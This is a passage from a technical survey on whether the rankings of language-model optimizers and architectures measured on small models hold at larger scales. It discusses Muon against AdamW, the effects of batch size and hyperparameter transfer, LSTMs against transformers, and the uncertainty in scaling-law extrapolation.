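and then solved for the D at which AdamW would match the rival's loss. Suppose the fitted curve is 0.8 · D^(−0.25) + 2.5, with D in billions. AdamW then reaches a loss of 2.950 with 10 billion tokens and 2.914 with 14 billion. A rival that reaches 2.914 with 10 billion tokens has a speed-up of 1.4. One that reaches 2.939 has a speed-up of 1.1, because AdamW would need 11 billion tokens for that. The two rivals differ by only 0.025 nats, so a small error in tuning can change a speed-up considerably.

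No optimizer exceeded a speed-up of about 1.4. The matrix-based ones reached about 1.3 on models of up to 520 million parameters and beat all the scalar-based ones, which averaged less than 1.2. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speed-ups of Muon and Soap fell to about 1.1, roughly the same as that of NAdamW, a variant of AdamW that looks slightly ahead when it averages gradients. The largest models, trained at 8 times the Chinchilla ratio, averaged 67.2% on ten standard tests with AdamW and 67.0% with Muon, so the small gain in loss no longer improved test scores.

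In these results, the lead shrinks but the ranking does not reverse. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW for a 7-billion-parameter model trained at the Chinchilla ratio. But that model is almost six times as large as any in the study, and the predicted gap is so small that a slight error in the fit could change the predicted winner.

A comparison can mislead even when the baseline is tuned, as happened with Sophia, one of the ten rivals. Sophia's inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than usual. With properly shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia on models below 500 million parameters.

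### Training length and crossings within a run

Muon was the best optimizer at 1 to 4 times the Chinchilla ratio, but Soap and Kron overtook it at 8 times. At 16 times, Soap beat Muon on both model sizes tested, and NAdamW also beat it on the smaller one. The team had retuned every optimizer at up to 8 times the Chinchilla ratio, so outdated settings probably don't explain why Soap and Kron overtook Muon there. The settings at 16 times came from the extrapolation formula and are less certain.

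Wen and colleagues suspect that Soap and Kron gain because, like AdamW but unlike Muon, they keep running averages of squared gradients. These averages would let them adapt to differences between directions that become important late in training. The researchers did not test this idea, for example by adding such averages to Muon.

The order of two optimizers can also change several times within a single run. Most training runs lower the learning rate gradually towards the end. While the learning rate is high, the parameters keep overshooting in some directions, which keeps the loss higher. As the learning rate falls, the overshooting fades and the loss drops quickly, by different amounts for different optimizers. In an invented example, Muon has a lower loss than Soap halfway through a run (3.10 against 3.15) but a higher loss at the end (2.95 against 2.93).

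For the same reason, the loss halfway through a 20-billion-token run isn't the loss a 10-billion-token run would reach, because the shorter run would already have lowered its learning rate. Reading a whole learning curve off one run can therefore misplace the point where two curves cross, or show a crossing that doesn't exist. Wen and colleagues also found that a different weight decay could make the loss fall faster at first and then level off too high. They recommend comparing only finished runs.

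### A benchmark with different winners

A similar benchmark by Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, produced a different result. They trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. At the largest size, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much slower running average of the gradient to AdamW, and MARS, which corrects the gradient to reduce noise. Both were well ahead of Muon and Soap. Soap beat AdamW in short runs but fell behind it in longer ones, whereas Wen and colleagues found that Soap's advantage grew with training length.

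The ten rivals in the other study did not include AdEMAMix, so the results of the two benchmarks conflict directly only on MARS, Muon and Soap. Wen and colleagues offer two explanations.

They first point to batch size. Their own batches contained at least 400,000 tokens, while the EPFL team did its most extensive tuning on small models with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which should favour optimizers that reduce noise, such as MARS. In the EPFL results, however, MARS did poorly at 16,000 tokens per batch and rose to second place at 262,000. It was also second on the 720-million-parameter model, where the batches contained a million tokens, so small batches can't explain its high rank there.

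The other explanation, learning rates, fits the evidence better. Wen and colleagues found that the best learning rates for models of 520 million parameters were mostly between 0.004 and 0.008. The EPFL team used 0.001 to 0.002 on its largest model, a range it chose from results on smaller models. When it tested five learning rates on its smallest model, Soap and Muon did best at the highest, 0.002, and might have done better still at a higher one. MARS did about equally well at all five. A range that stopped too low would have lowered the performance of Soap and Muon but not MARS.

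Training length may also have contributed. Semenov and colleagues tuned each optimizer for runs near the Chinchilla ratio and mostly kept those settings for longer runs. When they retuned the smallest model for a run eight times as long, Soap and Muon came closer to AdEMAMix. They also found that a weight decay of 0.5 was best for short runs and 0.1 for long ones, so some settings needed to change with training length. The direct test would be to rerun the 720-million-parameter comparison with higher learning rates and separate tuning for each length, but nobody has done this.

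Both teams agree that seemingly minor settings can decide the ranking. The original version of Muon applies no weight decay to the matrices it updates, and Semenov and colleagues found that adding it greatly improved Muon at all three model sizes they tried. They also revisited a published experiment in which Soap beat AdamW. AdamW beat Soap when they raised the experiment's very low weight decay, dropped an extra term from the loss and let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak instead of 10%.

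### Can batch size reverse a ranking after full tuning?

Batch size can change which optimizer is best, although it doesn't explain the success of MARS. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) trained a small language model on about 1.7 billion tokens, with batches of 128,000 to 2 million tokens. They tuned five optimizers separately at each batch size, changing one hyperparameter at a time. Soap was best at batch sizes up to 1 million tokens, by at most 0.012 nats. At 2 million it fell to third, 0.021 nats behind Shampoo.

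Muon and Shampoo also changed places between 512,000 and 2 million tokens, but they were less than 0.004 nats apart at both sizes. That is close to the 0.003 that Wen and colleagues used as the smallest improvement worth keeping, so this reversal is less certain than the one between Soap and Shampoo. The Soap and Shampoo reversal also appeared again when the researchers replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps the size of each matrix constant.

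With the amount of text fixed, a larger batch means fewer steps with less noise in each. Going from 128,000 to 2 million tokens per batch cuts the number of steps from about 13,000 to 800. Dang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why this can reverse a ranking. The loss is a bowl that is steep in some directions and flat in others. If h is the curvature in one direction, c the variance of the gradient noise from a single example and B the batch size, then a step changes the distance w from the bottom to

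(1 − s · h) · w − s · √(c/B) · z,

where z is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. SGD uses the same step size s = η in every direction. Newton's method, an idealized relative of the matrix-based optimizers, uses s = η/h, which means larger steps in flat directions.

Suppose h is 1 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the flat one, and there are 1,000 examples, enough for 1,000 steps of SGD with one example per batch. At η = 0.5, each SGD step multiplies the distance in the flat direction by 0.995, so less than 1% of it remains after 1,000 steps. At the same η, Newton's method halves the distance at every step but makes the noise in the flat direction 100 times as large as with SGD. The only way to reduce that noise is to lower η, which slows Newton's method in both directions.

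With 100 examples per batch, there are only 10 steps. SGD becomes unstable in the steep direction above η = 2, and even just below that limit it would still be at about 82% of its original distance from the minimum in the flat direction. Newton's method would be at 0.1%, with a tenth of the noise per step, so retuning SGD can't close the gap. Dang and colleagues proved that, for any large enough number of examples, there is a bowl on which fully tuned SGD wins with the smallest batch and fully tuned Newton's method wins with the largest.

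The proof shows that such a reversal can be real and not an effect of poor tuning. It doesn't explain why Shampoo in particular overtakes Soap, since both rescale the gradient using matrices. More direct evidence from language models concerns how changing the batch size affects the loss. Researchers increased the batch 16-fold partway through a Muon run and compared the loss with that of a run that kept the small batch. Keeping small-batch updates in the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions removed 35% to 59.5% of the resulting gap over the next stretch of training, at most of the points in the run. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by no more than 3%.

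*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that AdamW became unstable and gained little as batches grew, while Muon kept training well. Earlier studies cited by Choi and colleagues similarly found that the differences in training time between SGD, momentum and Adam widened with batch size. A laboratory that trains on thousands of chips uses large batches, so a comparison at small batch sizes may understate how much Muon would help that laboratory.

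### Did Muon lose its lead because of its settings?

A full search on a large model takes too much compute for most experimenters, so they tune a small model and use a rule to transfer the settings to the large one. If the rule suits AdamW better than Muon, Muon's advantage will seem to shrink as models grow. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suggest that this explains many of the conflicting results.

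Their rules aim to make each training step change a layer's output by about the same amount at any width, where width is the number of values each layer passes on. AdamW changes every entry of a matrix by about the learning rate. Each output sums contributions from all the inputs, so its change grows with width unless the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/width. Muon's update stretches its input by a factor of about 1 at any width, so its learning rate can stay the same for the square matrices inside the network.

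Keeping the weight decay coefficient λ fixed as a model gets wider works for AdamW but hurts Muon. At each step, weight decay shrinks the parameters by the fraction η · λ, where η is the learning rate. Qiu and colleagues found that this fraction should fall in proportion to 1/width for all the optimizers they tested. If a model becomes three times as wide, AdamW's learning rate drops to a third, and so does the fraction. Muon's learning rate doesn't change, so with the same λ its parameters shrink three times too fast.

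The team tuned each optimizer on a model of 190 million parameters, transferred the settings by these rules and trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Muon, Soap and Shampoo kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times over AdamW at every size. AdamW had its own best scaling rule, so an unfair baseline can't explain the result. When the team kept the learning rate and weight decay of the matrix-based optimizers constant, the speed-up disappeared quickly as models grew. Scaling Muon's learning rate and weight decay by 1/width, which works well for AdamW, left a speed-up of less than 1.1 times at 1.4 billion parameters.

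That is close to what Wen and colleagues measured at 1.2 billion parameters, but they did not use this rule. They predicted Muon's learning rate from a formula fitted to their own searches, and kept λ the same because they had classed it as stable in their test. Any fall in the predicted learning rate would have corrected part of the excess shrinkage, so it is unclear how much the shrinkage affected their Muon results.

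Other differences between the two studies don't easily explain the gap. Qiu and colleagues trained only at the Chinchilla ratio, with batches of about 120,000 tokens. Longer training and larger batches tend to help matrix-based optimizers, so Wen and colleagues should have found the larger gain. Qiu and colleagues also checked their settings on the larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay of all four optimizers, and none of these changes improved the results. Wen and colleagues confirmed their extrapolated settings at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, so the evidence favours a steady gain for Muon up to about that size, at least near the Chinchilla ratio. The October 2026 revision of Wen and colleagues' study still reports a decline to 1.1.

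Larger models have since been trained with Muon, including Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion parameters. This shows that Muon works at that scale, but not how a tuned AdamW would have compared. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares the two on models that generate data by removing noise, at four sizes from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss for most of training at every size.

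Similar rules for changing the batch size have been less reliable. Dang and colleagues tried 216 combinations of rules for adjusting Muon's settings on a language model and 648 on an image classifier. The best combination for the language model kept the learning rates fixed and raised weight decay in proportion to batch size. For the image classifier, the best combination raised the learning rates with the square root of batch size and kept weight decay fixed. Anyone who compares optimizers at a new batch size should therefore retune them.

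### Measuring time instead of tokens

The speed-ups so far are measured in training tokens and ignore the time an optimizer needs for its own calculations. Wen and colleagues justify this because good software can keep the extra time for matrix-based optimizers below 10%. With ordinary software, the extra time can be long enough to reverse the ranking. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, on two small language models and two image classifiers. But AdamW was ahead in training time on the language models, because Muon's own calculations took more than half of that time. AdamW also took less time than Muon to reach the same intermediate losses on the diffusion models at all four sizes, though intermediate losses are weak evidence about finished runs.

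AlgoPerf, a public benchmark, ranks optimizers by the time they take to reach a set result on fixed hardware. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced it, arguing that progress had stalled because the field had no convincing standard for comparisons. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The nine tasks include language modelling, translation, speech recognition and image classification. Each of the 13 entries had to use the same configuration for every task, except for the batch size.

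Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages the parameters over time instead of lowering the learning rate, came first, although it reached the target on only six tasks. The second-placed entry was nominally AdEMAMix but in practice a well-tuned AdamW, because its slow average was set to phase in over 500,000 steps and the longest task lasted about 113,000. An entry that did use the slow average came twelfth.

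The better of two Muon entries came sixth. It would have come first if the targets had been 12% easier, because it narrowly missed several of them. It scored 0.42, and the other Muon entry scored 0.28. Its faster software accounted for about 0.03 of the difference and its better hyperparameters for about 0.11.

To measure how much each optimizer depends on tuning, Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 100 configurations of four optimizers on all nine tasks. The scores below are the allowed time divided by the time needed to reach the target, averaged over the tasks. DiLoCo runs AdamW for a number of steps and then takes one larger step based on the total change.

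| Optimizer | Best configuration for each task | Best single configuration for all tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47% |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 66% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 42% |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61% |

Muon is clearly the best when tuned for each task, but NAdamW is slightly better if one configuration must be used for every task. Keeping the best of 100 results inflates the scores in the first column somewhat, but Muon's lead of 0.46 over NAdamW is large. With five or fewer random configurations, DiLoCo had the highest expected score, because only one of its 100 configurations failed badly, compared with at least 70 for each of the others.

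*When Does Muon Actually Win?* found the same weakness in Muon. For Muon, a configuration picked at random from the candidates was on average 13.7% worse than the best one, compared with 7.5% worse for AdamW.

### Does the winner in pretraining stay ahead after fine-tuning?

The optimizer with the lower pretraining loss may not produce the better model after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that models pretrained with Muon were better after fine-tuning when pretraining data were limited, but that models pretrained with AdamW were better beyond a certain amount of data. Larger models reached this crossover at fewer tokens per parameter.

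They explain this by how well a model's predictions withstand fine-tuning. A prediction is more robust if the correct token's score is far above the wrong tokens' scores, relative to the spread of those wrong scores. By this measure, Muon's models were more robust than AdamW's after short pretraining but less robust after long pretraining.

*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) points the other way. It covers models of 1.2 billion parameters pretrained with either optimizer at 1 and 8 times the Chinchilla ratio, and then fine-tuned with each of the two. Taking the better fine-tuning optimizer in each case, the percentages of correct answers were:

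| Test | Pretraining length | AdamW pretraining | Muon pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1× | 20.7 | 20.1 |
| GSM8K | 8× | 27.8 | 33.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1× | 15.7 | 18.7 |
| HumanEval | 8× | 18.3 | 23.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 1× | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| MBPP | 8× | 28.9 | 36.2 |

More pretraining data improved Muon's results relative to AdamW's on all three tests. The standard deviations, mostly between 1 and 3 points, were computed over three fine-tuning seeds, so they don't include variation between pretraining runs. AdamW might still overtake Muon beyond 8 times the Chinchilla ratio, or only on other fine-tuning tasks. Pretraining both models for longer and fine-tuning them on the tasks from both studies would help distinguish these possibilities.

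## Does the best architecture among small models stay best among large ones?

Laboratories usually test architectures on small models first, as they do optimizers. This works if the architectures' ranking stays the same as models grow. But gaps between architectures can widen with size, as the transformer's lead over the LSTM does, and some rivals that nearly matched the transformer at small sizes fell far behind at large ones. Poor tuning, which affects small models most, can produce the same pattern.

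### How two scaling laws cross or diverge

Suppose that at training compute C, the loss above the irreducible error is a · C^(−α) for architecture A and b · C^(−β) for architecture B. The two are equal at

C = (b/a)^(1/(β − α)).

If β is larger than α, A leads below this crossing point and B leads above it.

The size of B's lead also depends on the exponents. Let C_A be the compute that A needs to match a B model trained with compute C. Then

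a · C_A^(−α) = b · C^(−β), so C_A/C = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1).

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1, and B saves the same multiple of compute at every scale. If β is larger than α, the multiple grows as C^(β/α − 1).

Gundlach and colleagues fitted 39.7 · C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and 86.2 · C^(−0.093) for modern transformers, in nats above an irreducible error of 1.9. The ratio therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in compute. The rounded fits give these values:

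| Transformer's compute (operations) | Loss above the floor | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.80 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 15 |
| 10^17 | 2.26 | 3.7 × 10^18 | 37 |
| 10^18 | 1.83 | 9.1 × 10^19 | 91 |

The last row lies beyond the range of the experiments, whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Within the measured range, the curves only diverge. The two formulas cross at about 10^13 operations, with LSTMs ahead below that point, but the fits used only results from 10^16 operations upwards, so this crossing may not exist.

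### LSTMs and transformers

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had already found evidence of why transformers pull ahead. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and compared them at equal numbers of parameters. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later tokens. A likely reason is that an LSTM must store all the earlier text in an internal state of fixed size, while a transformer has direct access to each earlier token. The average loss combines early and late tokens, even though the architectures compare differently on each, just as it combines rare and frequent word sequences in n-gram models. A comparison on very short passages might have found no difference.

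Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens, which should have helped the LSTMs. But their training procedure passed gradients back through only 32 tokens at a time, which makes longer-range dependencies harder to learn. They used short runs to test eight learning rates for each architecture at each of 11 sizes, and took most other LSTM settings from Melis and colleagues' work. They acknowledge that a more extensive search might improve how LSTMs scale.

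The difference in exponents between LSTMs and transformers is probably real, although its exact size is uncertain. Between 10^16 and 10^17 operations, it amounts to about 6% of the LSTM's loss above the floor, or 0.17 nats. Poor tuning could explain the whole difference if the LSTMs achieved their best possible loss at the lower end of this range but were 0.17 nats worse than their best at the upper end. A shortfall of that size is possible, since Melis and colleagues' retuning of the LSTM also improved its loss by 0.17 nats. But the shortfall would have to grow with model size, and transformers, at least, become easier to tune as they grow. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol that found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs.

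A network that reads one token at a time can still scale well. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute, across almost five orders of magnitude.

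They attribute this to xLSTM needing less compute to run. A transformer compares each token with all earlier ones, so this part of its work grows with the square of the passage length, while xLSTM's work grows in proportion to the length. At 8,192 tokens per passage, the saving allows a larger model for the same compute. Among models that were the best size for their available compute, xLSTMs and transformers of equal size had about the same loss.

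Most of xLSTM's advantage would therefore disappear under a common estimate of compute, six operations per parameter per training token, which omits the operations used to compare tokens. The researchers also trained both architectures with a recipe developed for xLSTM, so tuning the transformer separately could narrow the gap. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM.

### Ten architectures with one training recipe

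Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with about 15 million to 40 billion parameters. All models trained for the same number of steps with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule. These are the validation losses of five architectures:

| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
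| Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Transformer with gated units | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 |

The Evolved Transformer, whose layout came from an automated search, is ahead of the plain transformer at the smallest size and behind at all the others. Its lead at the smallest size is only 0.02, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the random seed alone changes a model's loss by roughly that much. The smallest Evolved Transformer also used 8% more compute. Its deficit of 0.06 at the largest size is better evidence, so the safest reading is that the two architectures are tied at the smallest size and the Evolved Transformer is worse at the largest.

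Lightweight convolutions, which combine each token with its near neighbours, show a clearer change, from 0.03 behind at the smallest size to 0.26 behind at the largest. Someone who tested only the smallest models would have found the two architectures almost equal. Gated units, which let one part of a layer scale the output of another, had a lead that shrank from 0.12 to nothing.

The Switch Transformer, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, led at four sizes and then fell behind. Tay and colleagues warn in a footnote that they enlarged the biggest version in a "pretty sub-optimal way", so this reversal is probably weak evidence about the architecture.

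They also fitted a straight line to each architecture's results on logarithmic scales. The plain transformer had the steepest slope against compute, 0.54, compared with 0.49 for gated units, 0.44 for the Evolved Transformer and 0.32 for lightweight convolutions. They concluded that the plain transformer scales best, even though other designs often beat it at a given size. But the Universal Transformer had a steeper slope than the plain transformer when results were plotted against the number of parameters (0.56 versus 0.47). It reuses each parameter several times, so each one requires more compute.

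The shared recipe weakens these conclusions because it closely followed the one for T5, a fairly standard transformer, and may have suited the other architectures less well. The study didn't tune each architecture separately, so one that did poorly at larger sizes may scale badly or may just have needed different settings there.

Gundlach and colleagues found much less dependence on scale within the transformer family. They compared their modern transformer with a version that lacked four changes made since 2017: gated units, a newer way of encoding word order, a different learning-rate schedule, and a different type and position of normalization. The exponent was 0.089 for the older version and 0.093 for the modern one. Over a millionfold increase in compute, this difference would multiply the modern version's advantage by only about 1.9, whereas the difference between LSTMs and modern transformers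 would multiply the transformer's advantage by about 210.

The measured value of a change also depended on the rest of the model, so a component can look important in one architecture and make little difference in another, even at the same size. When the team tested the four changes one at a time on a small model, their gains in compute multiplied to 3.55, but the curves fitted to the two complete versions gave a combined gain of only 1.33. The team suggests that an old component may do worse in a modern model than it did in an old one.

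### What this means for measures of algorithmic progress

The best-known estimate of progress in language-model algorithms assumes that gains do not depend on scale. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed published test results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. In their formula, each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying model size and training data by constant factors. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain over the period at about 22,000-fold.

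If a new architecture improves faster with compute than older ones, its advantage grows as developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything else. Compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a fit based on calendar time can attribute gains from more compute to new ideas.

The apparent rate of progress then depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers, which, like the Switch Transformer, use only some of their parameters for each token. They assume these models need half the compute of ordinary transformers at every scale. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models therefore shows no progress relative to ordinary transformers, but improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs.

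Ho and colleagues had also tried versions of their formula that allowed different exponents. These explained 88% to 91% of the variation in held-out results, compared with about 91% for the version they chose. The historical data therefore hardly distinguish between the two explanations.

To find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild it from individual inventions. In small models, all the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, gave a combined gain of 7.9. Published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenizers raised this to about 76. They then extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the 2023 value of the compute trend for notable models (the best models of that year used more). There the total was 3,360, without the uncertain estimates for data and tokenizers:

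| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Other changes | 2.6 |

The second row shows that a gain can depend on scale even without a simple difference in exponents. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute for larger models, while in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the later rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 at 10^17 operations, by almost nothing at 10^19 and by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22. A comparison at 10^19 operations would therefore have shown almost no difference between the two rules.

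The first row relies on extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. When the researchers changed the difference in exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the LSTM's loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes the earlier estimate of 22,000, so the reconstruction doesn't refute that estimate, but it does suggest that someone training small models gained far less from the same inventions.

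Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises the separate objection that developers may choose how much compute to use partly according to how good their algorithms are. If the data don't record algorithm quality, the fit can't separate its effect from the effect of compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, correcting for this may reduce the estimated algorithmic progress about tenfold.

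The measured rate of progress also depends on the level of performance chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed for 60% accuracy in image classification halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a very wide range of estimates for newer models and has too few starting models at different levels of compute to test for scale dependence.

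These results affect forecasts of AI progress, which commonly multiply the quality of algorithms by the amount of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that this is wrong when algorithms help more at larger scales (scale-dependent algorithms). It also describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough compute to use them, so progress eventually stops if compute stops growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the past role of scale-dependent algorithms as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress without limiting compute would not work.

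### Small models need more tuning

Lourie and colleagues argue that scaling laws hold for small models too, but that researchers miss them because they tune too little. Many researchers have instead concluded that the laws only appear in larger models and that small experiments are therefore unreliable.

One study trained transformers with random hyperparameters and fitted a scaling law to the best results at sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters. It then checked the law's predictions for models of up to 268 million parameters.

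| Configurations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | no scaling law visible |
| 16 | too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | clear law, weak predictions |
| 256 | accurate predictions |

The method of counting parameters mattered little by comparison. Small models need so many trials because a smaller share of their configurations are good (7.9% at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million).

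Lourie and colleagues relate this to the number of hyperparameters that matter. Near the best configuration, the loss rises like the sides of a bowl, but only in some directions. If γ is the number of those directions, and M random trials all fall within the bowl, the expected gap between the best trial and the best possible loss shrinks as

M^(−2/γ),

ignoring the noise from seeds. Suppose 100 trials come close enough when γ is 2. With bowls of the same depth, about 14 trials would do as well when γ is 1, but about 860 would be necessary when γ is 3. In the experiments, γ fell to about 1 as models grew.

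Too little tuning can also make an architecture seem to scale better than it does. This can happen when the architecture is hard to tune only at small sizes, so that it looks bad in a small comparison but its forecast performance at large sizes is too good. In an invented example, an architecture's best loss above the floor is 1.00 at one level of compute and 0.80 at ten times that level. The same trend would give 0.41 after a further thousandfold increase in compute. If poor tuning raises the first loss to 1.05 but leaves the second unchanged, the curve looks steeper and the forecast drops to 0.35.

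Gundlach and colleagues point out that some architectures might do worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones, and the same problem makes them harder to find. Thorough tuning wouldn't make such an architecture win at small sizes, but it would show more accurately how quickly it improves as models grow. The dispute over Muon's shrinking lead among optimizers was also largely about how its settings should change with model size.

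### Normalization before or after each layer

To test their approach, Lourie and colleagues returned to a question that had taken researchers nearly three years to settle. Normalization rescales the numbers inside a network to keep them in a similar range. In a transformer, each layer f adds its output to its input x, and there are two common places to normalize:

- post-norm: x ← norm(x + f(x))
- pre-norm: x ← x + f(norm(x))

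The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, which made training sensitive to hyperparameters. Pre-norm appeared in 2018. A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of data. In 2020, a theoretical analysis showed that pre-norm improves the gradients at the start of training, and pre-norm became standard.

Lourie and colleagues trained both versions at three sizes. They randomly sampled each model's shape, such as its number of layers, along with its other hyperparameters.

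| Parameters | Pre-norm configurations | Post-norm configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 128 | 511 |
| 34 million | 128 | 512 |
| 134 million | 128 | 128 |

Post-norm got more trials because it was harder to tune, so unequal tuning effort can't explain a win for pre-norm. The experiment also took fairly little compute. When data grow in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. All the runs in the table together used about as much as 4.6 runs with a billion parameters.

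The team saved a copy of each model after every eighth of its training, then finished training each copy separately by lowering its learning rate. This gave results for eight amounts of data without using unfinished long runs in place of complete short ones. The team fitted scaling laws to the two smaller model sizes and checked them on the largest.

Before comparing the curves, they asked four questions about each version:

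1. *Was the tuning thorough enough?* If a random search has reached the bottom of the bowl, its best scores should follow a particular statistical distribution. The pre-norm scores did so readily. The post-norm scores did so only very close to the best one, which suggests that good settings are rarer.
2. *Does tuning get easier with size?* For pre-norm, scores increasingly clustered around the best loss. For post-norm, many configurations remained stuck at a worse loss.
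3. *Does the loss still reflect ability?* On several multiple-choice tests, models with the same loss had similar accuracy, whichever version they used.
4. *Does a scaling law predict the largest models?* The pre-norm law predicted them very well and the post-norm law reasonably well. More tuning might improve the post-norm law.

The third check matters because equal loss does not always mean equal ability. Tay and colleagues trained a plain transformer at the large size and an XL Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the network. Both models trained on the same text and had a loss of 1.61, but after fine-tuning, the plain transformer scored 78.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and the Funnel Transformer scored 68.0. Moving the normalization is a much smaller change than shortening the text, which may be why loss remained a good guide for that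 change.

Pre-norm scaled better than post-norm across the sizes tested. For larger sizes, fits that gave each version its own irreducible error predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm, while fits with a shared irreducible error predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead and its lead would grow with compute.

### Why the long-run winner is uncertain

As compute grows, the loss above the floor shrinks towards zero, and a long extrapolation ends up comparing the estimated floors. Small models say little about those floors because their losses are still far above them. The two invented curves below have floors of 1.0 and 0.5:

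first curve: 1.0 + C^(−0.1)
second curve: 0.5 + 1.5 · C^(−0.0613)

| Relative compute | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 | 1.14 |

These curves would be hard to distinguish in experiments at the first three levels, where they differ by at most about 0.01. At a million times the starting compute, the gap is 0.11. If the first curve came from pre-norm models and the second from post-norm models, post-norm would seem better at large compute because of a difference in floors that the data barely support. Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The laws were similar near the data but had very different floors.

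A good argument for a shared floor is that some uncertainty about the next word comes from the text itself and would remain for any model. Gundlach and colleagues used a single value for this reason, and when they fitted LSTMs and transformers separately, both floors came out close to 1.9. But an architecture that can't represent some pattern in language would have a higher floor, however large the model. For pre-norm and post-norm, assuming a shared floor and assuming separate floors predicted the results of the 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so we can't tell from these data which assumption is right.

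Knowing the floor would remove only part of the uncertainty. The curve would then be a straight line on logarithmic scales, but any error in its slope would make the forecast worse the further the line was extended. Suppose a researcher fits such a line to models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters and extends it to 70 billion, eleven doublings further. If the measured loss above the floor is 1% too high for the largest of the four models, the forecast rises by about 4%. If it is 1% too high for the smallest, the forecast falls by about 3.5%. These errors are large compared with the differences between good architectures. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that even doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%.

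Lourie and colleagues therefore judge architectures mainly by their curves near the measured sizes and by how hard they are to tune. They prefer pre-norm on both counts, but accept that post-norm could be better in theory. They limit this approach to models trained on the same data, because changing the data changes what a given loss implies about a model's abilities.

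## Do rankings of training data and fine-tuning methods carry over to larger models?

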